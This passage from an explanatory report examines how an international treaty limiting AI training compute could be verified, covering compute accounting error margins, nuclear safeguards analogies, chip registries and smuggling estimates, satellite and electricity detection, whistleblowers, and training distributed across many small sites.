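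The difficulty is that large clusters do so much computing. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and runs them at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 86,400 s = 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day

At this rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, takes about three days. Over a year the cluster performs 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. If the verifier knows that total only to within 5%, the uncertainty is 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for six runs of that size. The company could leave all six out of its declaration, and the declared total would still be within the verifier's margin of error.

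The same accounts would be more useful for a higher threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, because a run of that size would exceed the uncertainty of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. They would be almost useless for the proposed treaty's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. The cluster could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, and 62 such runs would fit within the uncertainty.

Even 5% would be hard to achieve. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have optimised it. The verifier could count busy chip-hours and assume, as in the audit of a single run, that the declared jobs ran efficiently, but this can make an honest developer look guilty. If the cluster's jobs ran at 30% utilisation and the verifier assumes 50%, the declared work accounts for only 60% of the chip-hours, leaving about 350 million a year unexplained.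 Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help developers reach the assumed efficiency.

The verifier could instead estimate how many operations the chips executed and compare that with the number the declared models needed. However, recomputing activations during training adds operations beyond that number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run that needed 10^25 FLOP but for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 could be recomputation or part of an undisclosed run. A treaty could cap the ratio of executed to required operations, but a strict cap would make training less efficient.

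A verifier with external sensors could also check, hour by hour, whether each chip's power use and network traffic match the pattern expected from its declared job. This check builds on the sensors' ability to tell training from inference. The verifier wouldn't have to estimate operations, but someone would have to work out the expected pattern for every job. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether a developer could fake a pattern.

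The accounts also have to cover chips that do no AI work. Petrie and colleagues suggest signed hardware records could show that some chips were idle, or that a company used its chips only for physical simulations in a particular month.

### Plutonium that inspectors cannot account for

Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of bookkeeping for decades. For each part of a plant, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates the material unaccounted for over a period:

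material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the answer would be zero. In practice, measurement error makes it vary around zero, which can conceal a small theft. A plant's operator can also falsify the records by understating inputs or overstating outputs and stock. In compute accounting, the equivalents are understating the work the chips did and overstating the compute used by declared jobs.

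The measurement uncertainty determines how small a loss inspectors can detect. Call the standard uncertainty σ. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm when the discrepancy exceeds 1.64σ. A real loss of exactly that size would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the discrepancy as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be twice as large:

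smallest loss detected reliably = 1.64σ + 1.64σ ≈ 3.3σ

Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measures it with a standard uncertainty of 1%, or 80 kilograms. Inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 260 kilograms or more. According to *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion*, the IAEA still aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", though it no longer applies this goal everywhere. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

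The 100,000-chip cluster has the same problem. If the 5% is a standard uncertainty, the verifier could reliably detect hidden work only if it totaled at least about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, equivalent to 20 runs at the EU threshold. Detecting a single run at that threshold would require a standard uncertainty of 0.24%.

Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how large a discrepancy can become. In 2003, Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than originally estimated. The missing 3% would have been enough for 25 bombs. A Japanese official attributed most of the shortfall to measurement shortcomings and miscalculations.

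More frequent balances help only against some errors. The cluster performs about 10^26 FLOP a month, so a 5% error is about half the compute of a training run at the EU threshold. If each month's error were independent, the uncertainty over a year would grow to only 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But a wrong assumption about utilisation would skew every month's figure in the same direction and bring the yearly uncertainty back to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. CNIC's *Data*, a review of Japan's plutonium stocks, similarly notes that unaccounted material can stay below one significant quantity every year and still exceed it over several years.

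Burr, Coulter and colleagues (2003), in *Solution Monitoring*, expected measurement uncertainty at large nuclear reprocessing plants to be too great to meet the detection goals, but reported that many specialists believed such plants could be safeguarded by combining material accounting with continuous monitoring and physical containment. Compute accounting probably needs such support even more, because inspectors can reweigh a store of plutonium but can't remeasure past chip-hours if nobody recorded them at the time.

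### Tracing chips from the factory

Chips are easier to count than operations, and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. If governments tracked every new accelerator from the factory to a monitored site, they would only have to search for chips sold before tracking began.

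Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, which count each chip as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced, which they use as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. This bound is loose, because a million H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours.

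The ledger is also an estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction that removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total, because the researchers had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the category for other owners. The correction was as large as the remainder Koopmanschap and Barten hoped to reach.

A sales ledger identifies a chip's buyer, but a registry would also record the chip's location and every later transfer. US export records do not do this. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these records capture cumulative shipments, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventories of the chips at each site. Foreign data centres with a special US authorisation do have to keep such inventories and report twice a year.

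### How many chips have gone missing?

Chip smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can go unrecorded. The smugglers are evading US export controls rather than a limit on training, but anyone running a chip registry would have to deal with the same kinds of intermediaries.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers used two methods. They started with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing, then discounted doubtful allegations and allowed for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of 530,000. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

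Two earlier estimates are lower. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) relied partly on online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% interval |
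|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The overlap between the ranges is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI based its market model on CNAS's. Epoch AI's other approach depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which the researchers estimated at 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%. They had no direct evidence for this share and were guided partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

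The allegations are also concentrated in a few cases. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, accounts for about 111,000 of the H100-equivalents described as diverted or missing. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia's later statement is right, more than a third of the alleged total was never missing. Epoch AI's model already allows for this possibility.

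Discrepancies between independent records can show investigators where to look. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

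### Inspecting buyers and cloud customers

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten ways to check chip exports that governments could introduce within about a year. They rate document checks low, because documents can be forged, and on-site inspections high. But inspections are labour-intensive and can fail. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that equipment works, as well as read its serial numbers. They also rate highly the untried idea of asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. Location checks by the chips themselves would provide more continuous evidence.

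Customer identification, which banks call "know your customer", can expose a chip buyer that is a front for someone else. Avellar and Grunewald give it a medium rating. It works before a sale but cannot show what happens to the chips afterwards.

Cloud companies could apply similar checks to customers who rent their chips, and an auditor could examine how much capacity each customer received. Billing records, which help confirm declared runs, would also help identify customers who should have declared one. US export rules currently generally allow Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and nobody publishes how many they use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives very rough bounds of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

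### Satellites and electricity records

A search for hidden sites can also start from the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection changes with size, and the table combines their findings with the time each site would need at 40% utilisation.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Very large site, difficult to conceal |
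| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 10 months | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 80 years | Nothing distinctive |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them, but they cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10-megawatt figure is based on one open study with a small sample, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it.

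Satellite detection looks fairly promising for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, since a site too small for satellites to find would need most of a year or longer to reach it. Runs at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be harder to find, because a site with 1,000 H100s could reach it in ten months and look like an ordinary commercial building.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate individually. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, among millions of other commercial customers with similar demand. The verifier would also need electricity companies to cooperate, which a hostile government could prevent.

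Epoch AI runs the largest public effort to map these sites. According to its *Methodology*, its database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the remainder is not secret; the researchers concentrate on large, recent sites, mainly in the United States. They learn of many sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then study each one with satellite images, permits and company documents.

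Researchers estimate a site's size by identifying its cooling equipment, counting the units and fans, and calculating how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they estimate the power available for computing, and then infer the number of chips. In the two cases where they could check a site's cooling capacity, their estimate of it was almost exact. They expect their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

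Mistakes can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. Analysts first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling outside. Even when the size estimate is right, the images don't show which company is using the chips.

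An error of a factor of 1.4 is small enough for deciding where to send inspectors but far too large for compute accounting. A site estimated to have 100,000 chips could have anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000.

### People who would know

Large training projects involve hundreds of people, and Baker and colleagues list those who might know about a violation. At a known cluster, they include the engineers who ran the undeclared job and the staff who manage the machines. For a hidden cluster, the list also includes builders, maintenance and security workers, equipment suppliers, and people in finance and procurement.

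Employees can provide useful evidence without knowing that anything is wrong. An engineer who used certain chips for one project in March could notice that the company's declaration assigns them to a different project that month. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier interview employees privately and ask them to check the parts of the declaration they know about. The verifier would interview many employees in a building it controls, so that the company couldn't tell who had reported something.

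Governments could set up whistleblower reward programmes without new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their tips, and the Senate has passed a bill that would offer rewards for reporting chip smuggling. It is unclear how well rewards would expose training runs hidden by a government, which can choose loyal staff, limit what each person knows and punish those who talk.

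Intelligence agencies can search for undisclosed training runs without the other side's consent, using informants, intercepted communications and financial records. But their findings are hard for third parties to check, and a government may be unwilling to reveal its sources to prove an accusation.

### Training spread over many small sites

All the methods that look for buildings assume that a large run needs a large site. Developers prefer large sites because chips in the same cluster can exchange results very quickly. Newer training methods need much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their results only occasionally.

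*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator to estimate whether a well-funded developer could exceed legal thresholds this way. It assumes that each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the strictest registration limit anyone has proposed. It also assumes that the sites communicate over ordinary internet connections and that training can last about two years.

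| Effective training compute (FLOP) | Number of sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one cluster (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first column counts compute after subtracting what is lost by training across separate sites. The last column also accounts for the small size of the models these sites can hold, since small models gain less from further training. By that measure, a single cluster could match the model from the $3.8 billion run with about a fifth of the compute.

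A legal threshold, however, covers all operations, regardless of how useful they were. In the 34-site example, only 37% of the work is effective, so the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in total, nearly three times the EU threshold.

These projections go well beyond anything developers have publicly done. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the experiments behind the simulator's main efficiency figures involved at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman considers the basic finding robust but the figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. Some assumptions also favour the developer, including ample new training data and a willingness to run a secret operation for years. Rahman estimates that at 10^25 FLOP, spreading out the training costs about three times as much as using one cluster, so a developer would have little reason to do it unless there were strict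 rules to evade.

Sites this small are well below the size that satellites or electricity records can pick out. Rahman rates the other options as follows.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
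| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Spreading a training run across more sites makes each site harder to detect but increases the number of chips and people involved. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1% chance per year of being reported, independently of the others. Over two years, the chance of at least one site being reported is 4% with two sites, 50% with 34, and nearly 100% with 4,706. Finding one site could also lead investigators to the others.

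Chip purchases are also easier to detect for larger runs. The 34-site run needs 544 chips, too few to distinguish from the errors in any current ledger. The 10^26 FLOP run needs about 75,000 chips, and Rahman expects financial investigators to notice spending on that scale by a private company in a market economy. Adding a memory limit to the registration rule would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

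Rahman concludes that existing technical measures are insufficient, but that registries, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make undisclosed training runs detectable again. Registries would take the longest to become effective. Not all chips already in use can be given location checks, and a developer could combine untracked older chips with newer, tracked ones in the same run.
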